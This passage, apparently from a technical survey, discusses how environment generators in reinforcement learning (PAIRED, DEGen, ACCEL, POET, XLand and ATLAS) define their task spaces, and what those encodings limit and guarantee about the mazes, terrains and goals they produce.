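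Larger grids were harder for replay even with the better score. The researchers compared it with DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), in which a learned generator builds the maze as the student explores. DEGen fills in only the cells that come into the student's view. It can therefore receive a reward after each part of the maze, whereas PAIRED's adversary must wait until the players have finished. The program prevents it from placing a second goal, key or door. The table shows the share of test trials solved, with all three methods using the new score:

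| Size of training mazes | Replay | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13×13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17×17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21×21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

Mead and colleagues attribute the decline of replay and ACCEL to the growing difficulty of finding levels that require the key. The evidence comes mainly from the largest grid, since replay and DEGen performed about the same at 17×17. Training on the two larger grids also lasted half as many updates, which may account for part of the drop from 13×13. Editing levels did not prevent ACCEL's decline, possibly because removing a single wall can open a way around the door, so an edit can easily make the key unnecessary.

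DEGen takes about four times as long to train as replay and is not always the best method. The choice of edits can matter as much as the size of the space. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, most random levels are impossible, and agents trained with domain randomization solved none of the twenty test puzzles. ACCEL did best. One of its edits adds or removes a box together with its target square, which lets difficulty rise one box at a time.

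### Curriculum or easy start?

Unlike replay, ACCEL edits levels and starts with easy ones. Gilewicz and colleagues set out to separate the effects of these two differences. They ran each of fourteen training methods five times on each of five simulated four-legged robots, 350 runs in total. Each run had a fixed budget of 300 million or 1 billion simulation steps, depending on the robot. A trial counted as a success if the robot travelled a set distance, scaled to its size, without falling.

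The most important comparison was with a method that only draws random levels from ACCEL's easy starting generator, without scores, a buffer or edits. Another method, common in robotics, gives each group of simulated robots one terrain and raises the terrain's difficulty a step whenever at least half of them succeed. In each table cell, the first figure is the success rate (in percent) on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty. The second is the success rate on terrain types that no method trained on, such as regular stairs and trenches.

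| Robot | Random, full range | Random, easy only | Robust replay | ACCEL | Stepwise difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5 / 52.5 | 90.2 / 55.4 | 86.9 / 55.1 | 90.5 / 57.5 | 87.7 / 58.9 |
| Go1 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 62.3 / 45.8 |
| Go2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 34.1 / 27.7 |
| Barkour | 20.9 / 22.3 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 60.1 / 42.8 |
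| Spot | 14.9 / 9.9 | 14.1 / 8.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 | 17.4 / 17.1 | 16.5 / 11.9 |

On random terrain, training on easy levels alone did about as well as ACCEL or better on every robot except Spot, where all fourteen methods were within four points of one another. The easy start is therefore enough to explain ACCEL's advantage over full-range randomization in those tests. On the unfamiliar terrain types, ACCEL beat the easy-only method on all five robots, by 2 to 10 points, so selecting and editing levels contributed something there. The simpler stepwise method beat ACCEL on three of the five.

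The comparison is slightly unfair to ACCEL, which used some of its training steps to score levels without learning from them. On Go1, its student learned from 786 million of the 1 billion steps. Results for Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training ended, so a longer run might change the ranking.

The easy-only students also did well far outside their training set. Fewer than one in a thousand of the quarter-difficulty test levels could have come from the easy generator. By contrast, full-range randomization used training levels from the entire parameter space, but it was not among the best methods for any robot when Gilewicz and colleagues tested the robots on new levels from that same distribution.

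## POET: terrain settings with maximum values

ACCEL's terrain settings for the two-legged walker match those of an older system, POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). They wanted a program that would keep inventing obstacle courses, and learning to cross them, indefinitely. A cap on obstacle size conflicts with that aim, so they replaced the terrain encoding a year later.

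### A population of courses and walkers

POET has no single student. It maintains up to 20 obstacle courses at a time, and each has its own simulated walker with a small neural network controlling its hips and knees. A run begins with one flat course and one untrained walker. From then on, POET works as follows:

1. At intervals, it looks for courses whose walker scores at least 200, which usually means that the walker can reach the end. It makes 512 altered copies of these courses, changing some of the settings and choosing a new random seed each time.
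2. Each copy starts with its parent's walker. POET discards the copy if that walker scores below 50 or above 300 on it.
3. POET tries the other walkers on the remaining copies, gives each copy the best one, and applies the 50–300 test again. A limited number of copies then join the population, and the oldest courses leave once it is full.
4. Every walker trains on its own course.
5. At intervals, POET also tests every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visitor outscores the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

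Wang and colleagues describe two ways for POET to choose when too many copies pass the test. In their main text, POET takes the copies with the lowest scores first, which favors difficulty, but in their pseudocode it takes the most novel first, which favors variety. A course is novel if its settings are far, on average, from those of its five nearest neighbors among all current and past courses.

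Transfers between courses proved essential. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle along without standing up. A copy moved to a course with small stumps, where it eventually had to stand and jump. When the copy's descendant returned to the flat course, it reached 349 points, compared with 309 for the shuffling walker after the same amount of training. Wang and colleagues also ran POET three times with transfers switched off, and none of these runs solved a course in their hardest category.

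### Five obstacle settings

The encoding describes a course by five kinds of obstacle setting:

| Setting | Initial value | Mutation step | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height (low, high) | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| Gap width (low, high) | 0.0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0, 10.0 |
| Step height (low, high) | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | Random, 0 to 0.6 | Random, 0 to 0.6 | 10.0 |

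The first time POET mutates a setting, the setting takes its initial value. Each later mutation adds or subtracts one step. As in ACCEL, the seed determines the individual obstacles within each range, so a course with a stump range of 0 to 5 can mix very small stumps with very large ones.

The number of possible settings is finite if roughness and the seed are left out. Assume that the two ends of a range move separately in whole mutation steps, that no value falls below zero, and that swapping the two ends makes no difference. Stump height then has 26 possible values (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 5.0), which form 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 ranges. Gap width and step height also have 26 values and 351 ranges each. With one to nine steps in a staircase, the total is

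351³ × 9 = 389,191,959 ≈ 4 × 10⁸

Roughness can take any value up to 10, and each combination can have many seeds, so the number of distinct courses is far larger. But Wang and colleagues' three main runs used only gaps, stumps and roughness, which leaves 351² = 123,201 combinations before counting roughness.

POET can therefore propose only strips of ground with stumps no taller than 5 and gaps no wider than 10. It can never add a low ceiling, a moving platform or a patch of ice. POET's settings also leave out gravity and friction, which are constants in docs.rs' *gmgn 0.4.3*, a later port of the walker simulator that POET adapted.

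The reward never varied either. At each time step, the walker receives

130 × forward movement − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × motor torque

or −100 if it falls, which ends the episode. Wang and colleagues argue in the same paper that the reward function must eventually change too if a process is to be truly open-ended, but they left that to future work.

### Maximum values, admission scores and leg length

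Some courses never appeared because the encoding ruled them out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can eventually "max out" the difficulty because gap width and stump height have maximum values, but it cannot do so quickly. Raising both ends of the stump-height range from 0 to 5 takes at least 26 successive mutations, and before each one a walker must score 200 on the course that POET copies.

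The admission filter also excludes courses, but which ones it excludes depends on the walkers. It rejects a flat course as too easy when a good walker scores 309 or 349 on it. To test hard courses, Wang and colleagues took three that POET had produced and solved, one with gaps, one with rough ground and one with stumps, and trained new walkers on them from scratch. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stop in front of the obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling. With only those walkers available, POET would have rejected all three courses as too hard. Its own walkers, which had trained on easier courses first, scored above the 230 needed to count each course as solved. A course that fails the filter early in a run may therefore pass it later, but POET cannot generate a stump of 5.2 at any point in the run.

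Neither POET's encoding nor its filter guarantees that an admitted course is solvable. A walker can score 50 by covering part of the distance and then standing still in front of a gap that no walker could cross. If the walker never reaches 200, the course produces no copies and eventually leaves the population.

The third limit is the walker's fixed body, which Wang and colleagues note restricts how wide a gap it can jump. In the docs.rs port of the simulator, a fully extended leg is about 4.9 terrain steps long, a terrain step being the horizontal spacing between points on the ground. POET's units appear to be terrain steps, because the port's standard course has stumps up to 2 steps high and gaps up to 3 steps wide, matching the figures Wang and colleagues give. If so, POET's tallest stump is slightly taller than the walker's leg is long, and its widest gap is about twice that length. The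 walker may or may not be able to jump obstacles of this size.

The 2019 paper contains two sets of maximum values. One is in the table of settings. The other appears in a formula for the distance between two courses, where Wang and colleagues divide each setting by its maximum:

| | Stump height | Gap width | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hard course that POET adapted | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
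| Minimum for POET's hardest category | 2.4 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Maximum in the distance formula | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Maximum in the table of settings | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The formula should give a distance of 1 between a flat course and one with every setting at its maximum. With the maxima from the table of settings, it gives 1.43, so the formula must use different maxima. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The main runs may have used tighter caps of 3, 8 and 8, which would have allowed only 136 × 231 = 31,416 combinations of stump and gap ranges, about a quarter of the earlier count. Alternatively, 3, 8 and 8 may be roughly the largest values that the runs reached, in which case the filter or the walker's body would have stopped POET before it reached the caps of 5, 10 and 10.

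Changing the body while keeping the maximum values would help to separate these limits. In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) ran POET with the same maximum values and the same 50–300 filter, but let the leg segments evolve up to 75% longer or shorter. On the scale above, the longest possible legs measure 8.5 terrain steps, so a stump of 5 would reach less than 60% of the way up them. The experiment doesn't show how much farther such walkers could get, because Stensby and colleagues report that their courses never became very difficult. Each run used about 1,900 processor hours, roughly a thirtieth of what the original runs used.

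### A network that draws the ground

In their 2020 summary of Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues called the original encoding "intrinsically capped". They replaced it with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that computes the ground height at a given horizontal position. Running it at every position along the course produces the terrain. The first networks have no hidden nodes and usually produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations then adjust connection weights or add and remove nodes and connections. Some nodes apply functions such as a sine or a square, and the ground becomes more intricate as the networks grow.

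Wang and colleagues write that these networks can in theory express any possible landscape at any resolution. That holds only for landscapes with a single ground height at each position, which excludes overhangs, tunnels and floating platforms. Within this restriction, the new encoding is much freer than the old one but harder to bound in advance. The weights stay between −10 and 10, but a network can keep acquiring nodes, so a designer cannot easily work out a maximum chasm depth from the weight limits. To enforce one, the designer would have to draw each ground line and measure it, whereas the original table capped stump height at 5.

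The new encoding also required a new measure of novelty. POET had compared courses by their settings, but two networks with similar weights may generate very different terrain. Enhanced POET instead runs all current and past walkers on each course, ranks them by score, and treats two courses as different if they produce different rankings. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground, where its gait wastes energy, and first among high stumps. The program clips very low and very high scores before ranking the walkers, so that differences between clear failures, or between easy successes, don't count as novelty.

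The third change made transfers stricter. A visiting walker now has to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, first without training on the course and again after one training step. On the original encoding, this reduced the success rate of replacement attempts from about 50% to 22%. Wang and colleagues interpret the earlier rate as a sign that many transfers had succeeded by luck.

Enhanced POET produced some courses that other methods could not solve. Wang and colleagues picked 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs, and gave two standard learning algorithms as much simulated experience on each course as POET had used. They trained walkers either directly on the finished course or on a series of versions that rose from flat ground to full height in steps of 2%. Both approaches solved courses from early in the runs, but neither came close to POET on the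 late ones.

### ANNECS and the plateau

An open-ended process has no final test on which to score it, so Wang and colleagues proposed a running count, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When POET creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every walker from the whole run so far, including those no longer in use.
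- Some walker eventually solves it.

An impossible course adds nothing, and neither does one that an archived walker already finds easy, even if it looks unlike any earlier course. The check against archived walkers matters because POET's walkers tend to be specialists. Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from one run on its first 80 solved courses and found none that could handle most of them.

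Wang and colleagues ran the original and the enhanced system five times each. The two ANNECS curves rose at a similar rate at first, but the original system's curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced system's curve rose slightly more slowly after 30,000 iterations but was still rising at 60,000. They conclude that the original encoding supports only a few types of regular obstacle, so POET gradually ran out of novel courses.

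POET cannot have run out of new courses by trying every setting. According to the appendix to the 2020 paper, it generated a round of new courses every 150 iterations, or 133 rounds by iteration 20,000. If each round produced 512 copies, as in 2019, POET had made at most 68,096 by then. Even if no two were alike, that is little more than half of the 123,201 combinations of stump and gap ranges, a figure that leaves out roughness. By then, POET was running short of courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers so far, and that some walker could go on to solve. The encoding is one reason for the shortage, since it offers only a few kinds of difficulty. The walker's body and its ability to learn also determine which of the remaining courses can add to the ANNECS count. The ANNECS curve alone doesn't show how many of those courses were impossible and how many POET failed to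 solve.

### Three changes at once

The comparison has another weakness. The enhanced system differed from the original in its encoding, its measure of novelty and its transfer rule, so the two curves show only the combined effect. Wang and colleagues did test the novelty measure and the transfer rule separately, with the original encoding in both cases:

| Change | Courses produced | Computation, relative to original POET |
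|---|---|---|
| New novelty measure | Same variety and difficulty | 82.4% more |
| New transfer rule | Same variety and difficulty | 20.3% less |

If the two effects multiply, the original encoding with both changes would need about 45% more computation to produce the same courses. Efficiency alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the enhanced system kept going, which makes it more likely that the encoding was the main cause.

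But these tests measured how quickly each method reached a given level of difficulty, and a slower method can still get farther in the end. For example, the new novelty measure might keep finding useful courses that the old one would have ranked low because their settings were familiar. The missing experiment is a run of 60,000 iterations with the original encoding and both of the other changes. If its ANNECS curve also flattened near 20,000, the encoding would be responsible for nearly all of the difference. The opposite test, with the new encoding and the old novelty measure, is hardly possible, because the old measure relies on settings that CPPN courses don't have.

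Research outside POET shows that the encoding alone can greatly change the range of terrain a search finds. In *Assessing Evolutionary Terrain Generation Methods for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Howard, Kannemeyer and colleagues (2022) evolved three-dimensional terrain for a two-legged robot with five different generators. Three used mathematical noise functions, one was a neural network trained on scans of real land, and one was a CPPN. All five used the same search procedure, which sorted terrains into a grid by two measured features and tried to fill as many cells as possible. When the features were roughness and local height differences, the CPPN filled 23% of the grid, and none of the others filled more than 4%. The study didn't include POET's table of obstacles, and a wide range of terrain doesn't ensure that walkers will keep learning from it. But it did isolate the effect of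 the encoding, which the comparison of the two POET systems did not.

The walkers' neural networks also affect the ANNECS curve. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, reran Enhanced POET with 20 active courses instead of 40 and compared different controllers. All of the runs used CPPN courses. With the original controller (two hidden layers of 40 nodes), ANNECS growth slowed after about 13,000 iterations. With layers of 20 nodes, ANNECS was much lower throughout. When the controllers could grow during training, ANNECS kept rising at a steady rate in the best version.

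Nasir and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited capacity of a fixed network. Their evidence is thin because they ran each method only twice, and the growing controllers also used a different training algorithm and many more trial runs. The comparison between 20 and 40 nodes is better controlled because only network size changed. It shows that a low count can result from a weak walker as well as from a narrow encoding. However, network size can't explain the gap between the two curves in the 2020 paper, because the original and enhanced systems used controllers of the same size.

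### What the new encoding left fixed

Enhanced POET changed the shape of the ground and little else about the problem. The walker kept its two legs, four motors and 24 sensor readings, and the physics and reward formula stayed the same. Every course still ran from left to right in two dimensions, and every episode ended within 2,000 time steps. A CPPN can generate a mountain range or a field of jagged rocks, but it can't create a task that requires the walker to turn back, stop at a marked place or carry something.

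Wang and colleagues expect the enhanced system's ANNECS curve to level off as well, once it runs out of new terrain that the walker could physically cross. They attribute this limit to the obstacle-course world and consider the algorithm itself arguably unbounded. In 2019 they had suggested widening that world by evolving the walker's body along with the terrain and by encoding the reward function so that POET could vary it too. Enhanced POET did neither, so the walker's goal on every course was still to move right without falling.

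## XLand: goals built from a fixed list of relations

In XLand, a 3D simulator from DeepMind, the generator sets the goal as well as the layout. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in XLand on about 700,000 different games. An XLand task combines a world (terrain, objects and starting positions), a game (one goal for each player) and the policies of the other players, called co-players. The generator builds worlds and goals from lists of parts that the designers wrote beforehand. Most co-players are neural networks from earlier rounds of training, and nobody listed their possible behaviors in advance.

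### Worlds made of tiles

A world is a walled rectangle divided into a grid. The generator fills the grid one cell at a time with ready-made tiles: flat floors at six heights, ramps and diagonal pieces. After each placement, it rules out tiles that no longer fit in the remaining cells, so that ramps lead from one level to the next. The largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playable area.

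Objects come in three colors (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab), in varying sizes. Up to three players each have one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting place. An episode always lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes, and the players' controls never change.

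The tile rules affected what the agent learned. Stooke and colleagues hand-built some test worlds that break those rules. In one, the target pyramid stands on an upper floor with no ramp. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another, a chasm with no way out separates the agent from its target. The agent fell in. No training world contained an inescapable region, so the agent had never needed to avoid one. The simulator could represent such a chasm, but the generator's rules alone kept it out of training.

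### Four relations and 212 statements

Goals consist of statements about the current state of the world. Each statement uses one of four relations:

| Relation | When it is true | Statements in the published list |
|---|---|---|
| near | Two things are at most one meter apart | 54 |
| on | A player or object touches a floor of a given color | 66 |
| see | A player has something in view, or nothing blocks the line from an object to something else | 74 |
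| hold | A player is holding an object | 18 |

The total is 212, and every statement also has a negated form. The paper's text mentions five floor colors, but its list contains six, and the total requires all six.

Some omissions are easy to overlook. No statement includes a slab, so a slab can be an obstacle or a tool but never a target. No statement describes two players being near each other, and the closest substitute is a goal that requires both to be near the same object. "Opponent" means any co-player, so a goal in a three-player game cannot specify a particular co-player.

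A goal is a list of options, and each option is a list of statements. The player earns 1 at every time step in which all the statements of at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise:

r(s) = max over options i of [ min over statements j in option i of φᵢⱼ(s) ]

Here φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if statement j of option i is true in state s, and 0 otherwise. The minimum acts as "and", and the maximum acts as "or".

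One of the paper's examples has two options:

1. Hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere.
2. Be near a yellow sphere and see an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere.

Suppose the player and the opponent are both empty-handed, and the player stands beside the yellow sphere, watching the opponent. Option 1 gives min(0, 1) = 0 and option 2 gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, so the reward is max(0, 1) = 1. If the opponent picks up the yellow sphere, option 2 drops to 0 and the reward falls to 0. The player can restore the reward by picking up a purple sphere while staying near the yellow one, which satisfies option 1. A player who satisfies the goal for 300 time steps collects a total reward of 300 before discounting.

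Because the reward depends only on the current state, no goal can require the player to visit one place and then another. The reward is also never negative, so the generator can withhold reward for a forbidden act but cannot penalize it.

### Sixteen goals from two statements

Take statement A, "I am holding the purple sphere", and statement B, "I am near the yellow cube". At any moment both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is. A goal either rewards or does not reward each of these four truth states, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible goals:

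| Truth states rewarded | Number of goals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A and not A |
| 1 | 4 | A and B |
| 2 | 6 | Exactly one of A and B |
| 3 | 4 | A or B |
| 4 | 1 | A or not A |

Lists of options can express all sixteen. "Exactly one of A and B", for example, becomes (A and not B) or (B and not A). The same method, with one option for each combination of truth values that should earn reward, works for any number of statements, so the and/or form can express every Boolean formula over them. The vocabulary therefore limits the goals far more than the syntax does. No combination of the 212 statements produces a goal about how fast a sphere rolls or how heavy it is.

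The goals in the first and last rows are trivial, because every policy does equally well on them. Stooke and colleagues removed games whose goal is trivial for the main player, but their test uses only truth states. The goal "I am not holding the purple sphere" gives reward in two of the four states, so it passes, even though a player can collect nearly full reward by standing still.

In practice, the generator also allows at most three options per goal and three statements per option. These limits exclude no goals built from two statements, but they exclude at least one of the 2⁸ = 256 goals that can be built from three. A goal that rewards states where an odd number of the three statements are true needs four options, because no two of its four rewarded states can share an option.

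### What the large numbers count

Stooke and colleagues report more than 10¹⁶ different topologies for worlds of 9×9 tiles, counting only layouts in which the ramps connect properly and a player can move freely around at least half the area. An exact count is too hard, so they estimated a lower bound. They took every other tile in each direction, which gives a 5×5 subset, and assigned each tile one of six heights, for 6²⁵ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ combinations. In a random sample of 200,000 combinations, about 0.07% allowed travel between any two of those tiles, and each such combination extends to at least one complete world. Multiplying 3 × 10¹⁹ by 0.07% gives about 2 × 10¹⁶. They say their figure already accounts for eight rotations and reflections, but dividing 2 × 10¹⁶ by eight gives only 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The true number may still be much higher, since the method gives a lower bound.

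For games, the paper assumes about 200 statements and goals with three options of three statements each. It reports more than 10¹⁸ goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. If the 200 statements exclude negations, as the published list does, the paper's formula for the lower bound gives even more goals:

(1/3!) × Π [C(200 − 3i, 3) × 2³], for i = 1, 2, 3, ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰

The binomial term counts the ways to choose three statements for an option, 2³ counts the ways to negate some, all or none of them, and dividing by 3! removes the order of the options. There are then about 10⁴⁰ two-player games.

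Whether one statement is true can depend on whether others are, though the formula treats them as independent. For example, a small cube can rarely touch two distant floors at once. Many goals that are written differently therefore reward the same behavior. The count is also a poor measure of how varied the goals are, since swapping a yellow sphere for a purple one makes a new goal but not a new kind of problem.

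### The formal definition and the working generator

Stooke and colleagues define the task space as

W × ∪ₙ (Gⁿ × Πⁿ⁻¹), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

where W is the set of worlds, G the set of goals and Π the set of policies. A task with n players needs n goals and n − 1 co-player policies. The definition sets no upper limit on n and admits any policy at all. The generator that supplied the tests, and in much the same way the training tasks, covered a far smaller space:

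| | Formal definition | Working generator |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Any number | Two or three |
| Goals | Any Boolean formula over the statements | Up to three options of up to three statements |
| Different statements per game | No limit | Six |
| Co-players | Any policy | A small pool of existing policies |
| Trivial goals for the main player | Included | Removed |

The final test set contained 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. Each pair appeared with seven different co-players, for 11,746 tasks.

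Even within these limits, random combinations of statements almost never produce an important type of game, the fully competitive one. Stooke and colleagues measure how competitive a game is by taking the truth states in which at least one player earns reward and finding the share in which another player earns none. The generator therefore starts from a random game and makes small changes, such as negating a statement or copying an option from one player's goal to the other's, until the game is close to a target level of competitiveness.

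A filter then chose among the generated tasks. Before training on a task, the program played it ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acts at random. It accepted the task if all of the following held:

- The agent seldom achieved a high score.
- The agent usually beat the random policy by some margin.
- The random policy's average score was low.

The last test can catch goals that are trivial in practice, such as not holding a sphere. During training, the program adjusted the thresholds by copying and altering the settings of the more successful agents. In one comparison, removing the filter cut the agent's score on its weaker tasks (the 10th percentile) by about 65%.

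### Other players

The goal language includes the negation of every goal, so with two players it includes games in which one player earns reward exactly when the other does not. Each goal may be harmless alone, so a designer who wanted to exclude such games would have to restrict which goals can appear together. Stooke and colleagues wanted competition and made no such restriction. From the third generation of agents onward, the filter selected increasingly competitive games and stronger co-players, although nobody had programmed it to favor either. The agents learned to tag a player who was holding an object they needed, whatever that player's goal was.

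The pool of co-players began with one policy that never moves and one that acts at random. After each generation of training, the best agent joined the pool. Each of these agents pursues whatever goal the game gives it, so a single network can behave in many ways. A designer can tell which states a goal rewards by reading it, but can't tell what a network will do by reading its weights. Procgen's seeds are hard to interpret in a similar way, but a co-player also reacts to the student. The simulator limits co-players to the ordinary controls and gadgets, so they cannot walk through walls, but no grammar restricts their behavior further.

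Co-players also affect whether a task is solvable. If the goal is for the opponent to hold a purple cube, the agent needs the opponent to cooperate. The final agent earned some reward on all but about 5% of the test tasks. Nearly all of the failed tasks required it to make a co-player hold something or stand on a particular floor, and one was impossible because of a physics bug. Stooke and colleagues judged that no human could have solved the failed tasks either.

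A goal of this kind becomes possible with a different co-player. In one hand-built task, the co-player follows the agent, so the agent can lead it to the required floor. The agent failed at first but succeeded consistently after 30 minutes of additional training on that task. Checking only the world and the goals could not have shown whether the task was solvable.

### Rules that create and remove objects

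In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues added production rules to XLand and called the result XLand 2.0. A production rule has a condition and a list of objects to create, which may be empty. When the condition is met, the objects in the condition disappear and the listed objects appear. The agent, AdA, attempts each task several times and keeps its memory between attempts, so it can discover hidden rules by experiment.

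Suppose the goal is to hold a black cube, the world contains none at the start, and there are three rules:

| Condition | Object created |
|---|---|
| The yellow sphere is near the purple pyramid | Purple cube |
| The player holds the purple cube | Black cube |
| The yellow sphere touches the black pyramid | Yellow pyramid |

The player brings the yellow sphere to the purple pyramid, picks up the purple cube that appears, and then picks up the black cube that replaces it. If the sphere touches the black pyramid first, both vanish. Without another yellow sphere, the player cannot succeed until the next attempt. Bauer and colleagues added such dead ends to discourage agents from triggering every rule they could find.

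The parameters in PAIRED's mazes changed only where things were. Production rules also let the generator change what happens when two objects meet. Chains of these rules can require events to happen in a certain order, which the original goals could not.

At the same time, Bauer and colleagues made the goals simpler. Each goal is now a single statement or its negation, so "Hold the purple sphere while near the yellow sphere" is no longer possible. Rules don't fully replace such combined goals, because every rule in their tasks has only one condition and takes effect as soon as that condition is true. Bauer and colleagues also added one relation, touching, and no statement now refers to floors.

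They also restricted multiplayer games to two players with the same goal, so neither can gain by thwarting the other. The program that sampled the games imposed this restriction; the goal language still contains negation, so it can express opposing goals. Co-players can still do harm. The pool of co-players starts with a policy that acts at random, which could easily trigger a dead end by accident, and a copy of the learning agent joins after every 500 million training frames.

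### A pool of 25 billion tasks

Bauer and colleagues estimate that goals and production rules can form at least 10⁴⁰ distinct tasks. They assume four shapes, three colors, seven kinds of statement, at most five rules that each create up to three objects, seven ways to hide information about the rules, and at most 20 objects in a world. This happens to be close to the number of two-player games that the 2021 formula gives with 200 statements, but the two spaces contain very different problems. Neither figure includes the variety of worlds.

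Training used only tasks from a pool that the researchers had generated in advance. To make a single-player game, the program:

1. draws a goal at random;
2. adds a chain of one to four rules that leads to the objects in the goal;
3. places the objects that the first rule needs in the world, with up to ten distractors;
4. adds dead-end rules and decides which parts of the rules to hide.

The largest pool combined 500,000 games with 50,000 worlds, for 25 billion tasks. Those 500,000 games are about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ of the 10⁴⁰ possible combinations of goals and rules.

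The researchers tried two ways of choosing tasks from the pool. The first, an extension of the 2021 filter, compared the agent with a policy that does nothing. It accepted a task if the agent's scores varied enough, differed enough from the idle policy's, and were not too often high. It was also meant to reject tasks on which the idle policy did too well, but the published threshold for this test was 1.1 times the length of an attempt. A player can earn at most 1 per time step, so the test appears never to have rejected anything. The second method was prioritized level replay, with an archive of 1,000 tasks. Both methods did much better than uniform sampling, and replay did better than the filter, especially when the agent had many attempts.

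Bauer and colleagues tested the effect of pool size by training agents of two sizes on the 25 billion tasks and on a pool of 200 million (50,000 games in 4,000 worlds), for the same number of steps. Agents of both sizes scored higher on new tasks when trained on the larger pool, particularly on the tasks where they did worst. The larger network gained more, which suggests that large networks overfit a small pool more easily. The larger pool had 10 times as many games and 12.5 times as many worlds, so the experiment doesn't show which increase mattered more.

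Another comparison kept the number of tasks similar but reduced the variety of terrain. One pool used 4,000 worlds, and the other used 5,000 arrangements of objects in a single empty room. Both used 50,000 games. In the empty room, performance began to fall once the network's main component exceeded 42 million parameters. With varied terrain, it kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size in this comparison. The two groups had different teacher networks early in training, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result suggests that the number of tasks is not enough to judge a parameter space by.

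AdA also struggled with some situations that were possible in the space but seldom came up. In a hand-built task called Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object to move another, a situation that Bauer and colleagues note is extremely rare in XLand. Human players could solve the task, but AdA could not.

### Generating instructions and levels together

ATLAS (Furelos-Blanco et al., November 2025) has a goal language that makes the order of steps explicit. It represents each instruction as a reward machine, a small diagram of states that tracks how much of the instruction the agent has completed. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine moves to a second state when the agent reaches a ball and to a final state when the agent then reaches a red square. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the machine enters the final state. A visit to a red square before the ball does not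 count.

The vocabulary is again a fixed list, whose 889 entries cover being in front of an object, carrying one and seeing two objects side by side. The objects are balls, squares, keys and doors in six colors, and doors can be open, closed or locked. The standard generator chains one to five entries into an instruction, which allows about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ instructions if any entry can fill any step. It never produces an instruction that depends on the agent's viewpoint, such as "go to the ball on your left".

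Bauer and colleagues had already used replay to choose combinations of goals, rules and worlds, so Furelos-Blanco and colleagues slightly overstate the novelty of varying both the instruction and the level. Their method, ATLAS, does add instructions with explicit steps, edits to both the instruction and the level, and experiments in which most combinations of the two are impossible.

In those experiments, the program drew the instruction and the level independently, and only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. For example, an instruction might require a red door in a level with no doors. Agents trained with domain randomization solved almost nothing. Robust replay and ACCEL did far better because they kept pairs with high estimated regret. The solvable share of their stored pairs eventually approached 100%.

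The researchers then sampled only instructions that mentioned objects present in the level, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. The remaining failures included levels where the necessary key existed but the agent could not reach it. Ruling these out might require solving each task while generating it, which the researchers did not attempt.

With this change, domain randomization caught up with the other methods, solving about 92% of 150 hand-designed problems. Replay and ACCEL improved by only 1 to 3%. A simple restriction on what the generator could propose removed almost all of the advantage of a sophisticated selection rule, at least in final performance. The selection rule is still useful where nobody knows how to write such a restriction.

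ATLAS's version of ACCEL can edit the level, the instruction or both. It can also turn a failed attempt into an easier task by cutting the instruction off after the last step the agent completed, so the shorter task is known to be possible. These shortened tasks were rare among the stored tasks because they require an attempt that ends partway through an instruction.

Removing either level edits or instruction edits made performance significantly worse. Making three edits at a time instead of the standard seven to ten lowered performance by about 15%, and making only one lowered it by about 40%. A single edit may often create a mismatch between the instruction and the level, for example by requiring a key that the level lacks, which a second edit would then have to add.

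## What designers could and could not guarantee about every generated task

The five systems have very different generators, but in each system, any property shared by every setting in Θ holds for every level the generator proposes. Nobody has to study the network of PAIRED's adversary, for example, to know that its next maze will contain exactly one goal.

If any setting lacks the property, however, a generator rewarded for finding such settings may find them, even if they are rare. On the 3×3 grid with at most two walls, a uniform draw over levels produces an unsolvable one 2.3% of the time, but picking one every time is optimal for a minimax adversary. A low failure rate under random sampling is therefore weak evidence about how often a generator that searches will produce failures.

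### What the argument assumes

These guarantees hold only if the code implements the encoding as its designers describe it. PAIRED's guarantee of one agent and one goal depends on the step that moves the goal when the adversary puts it on the agent's tile. A bug in that step could produce faulty mazes, and an adversary might learn to trigger it.

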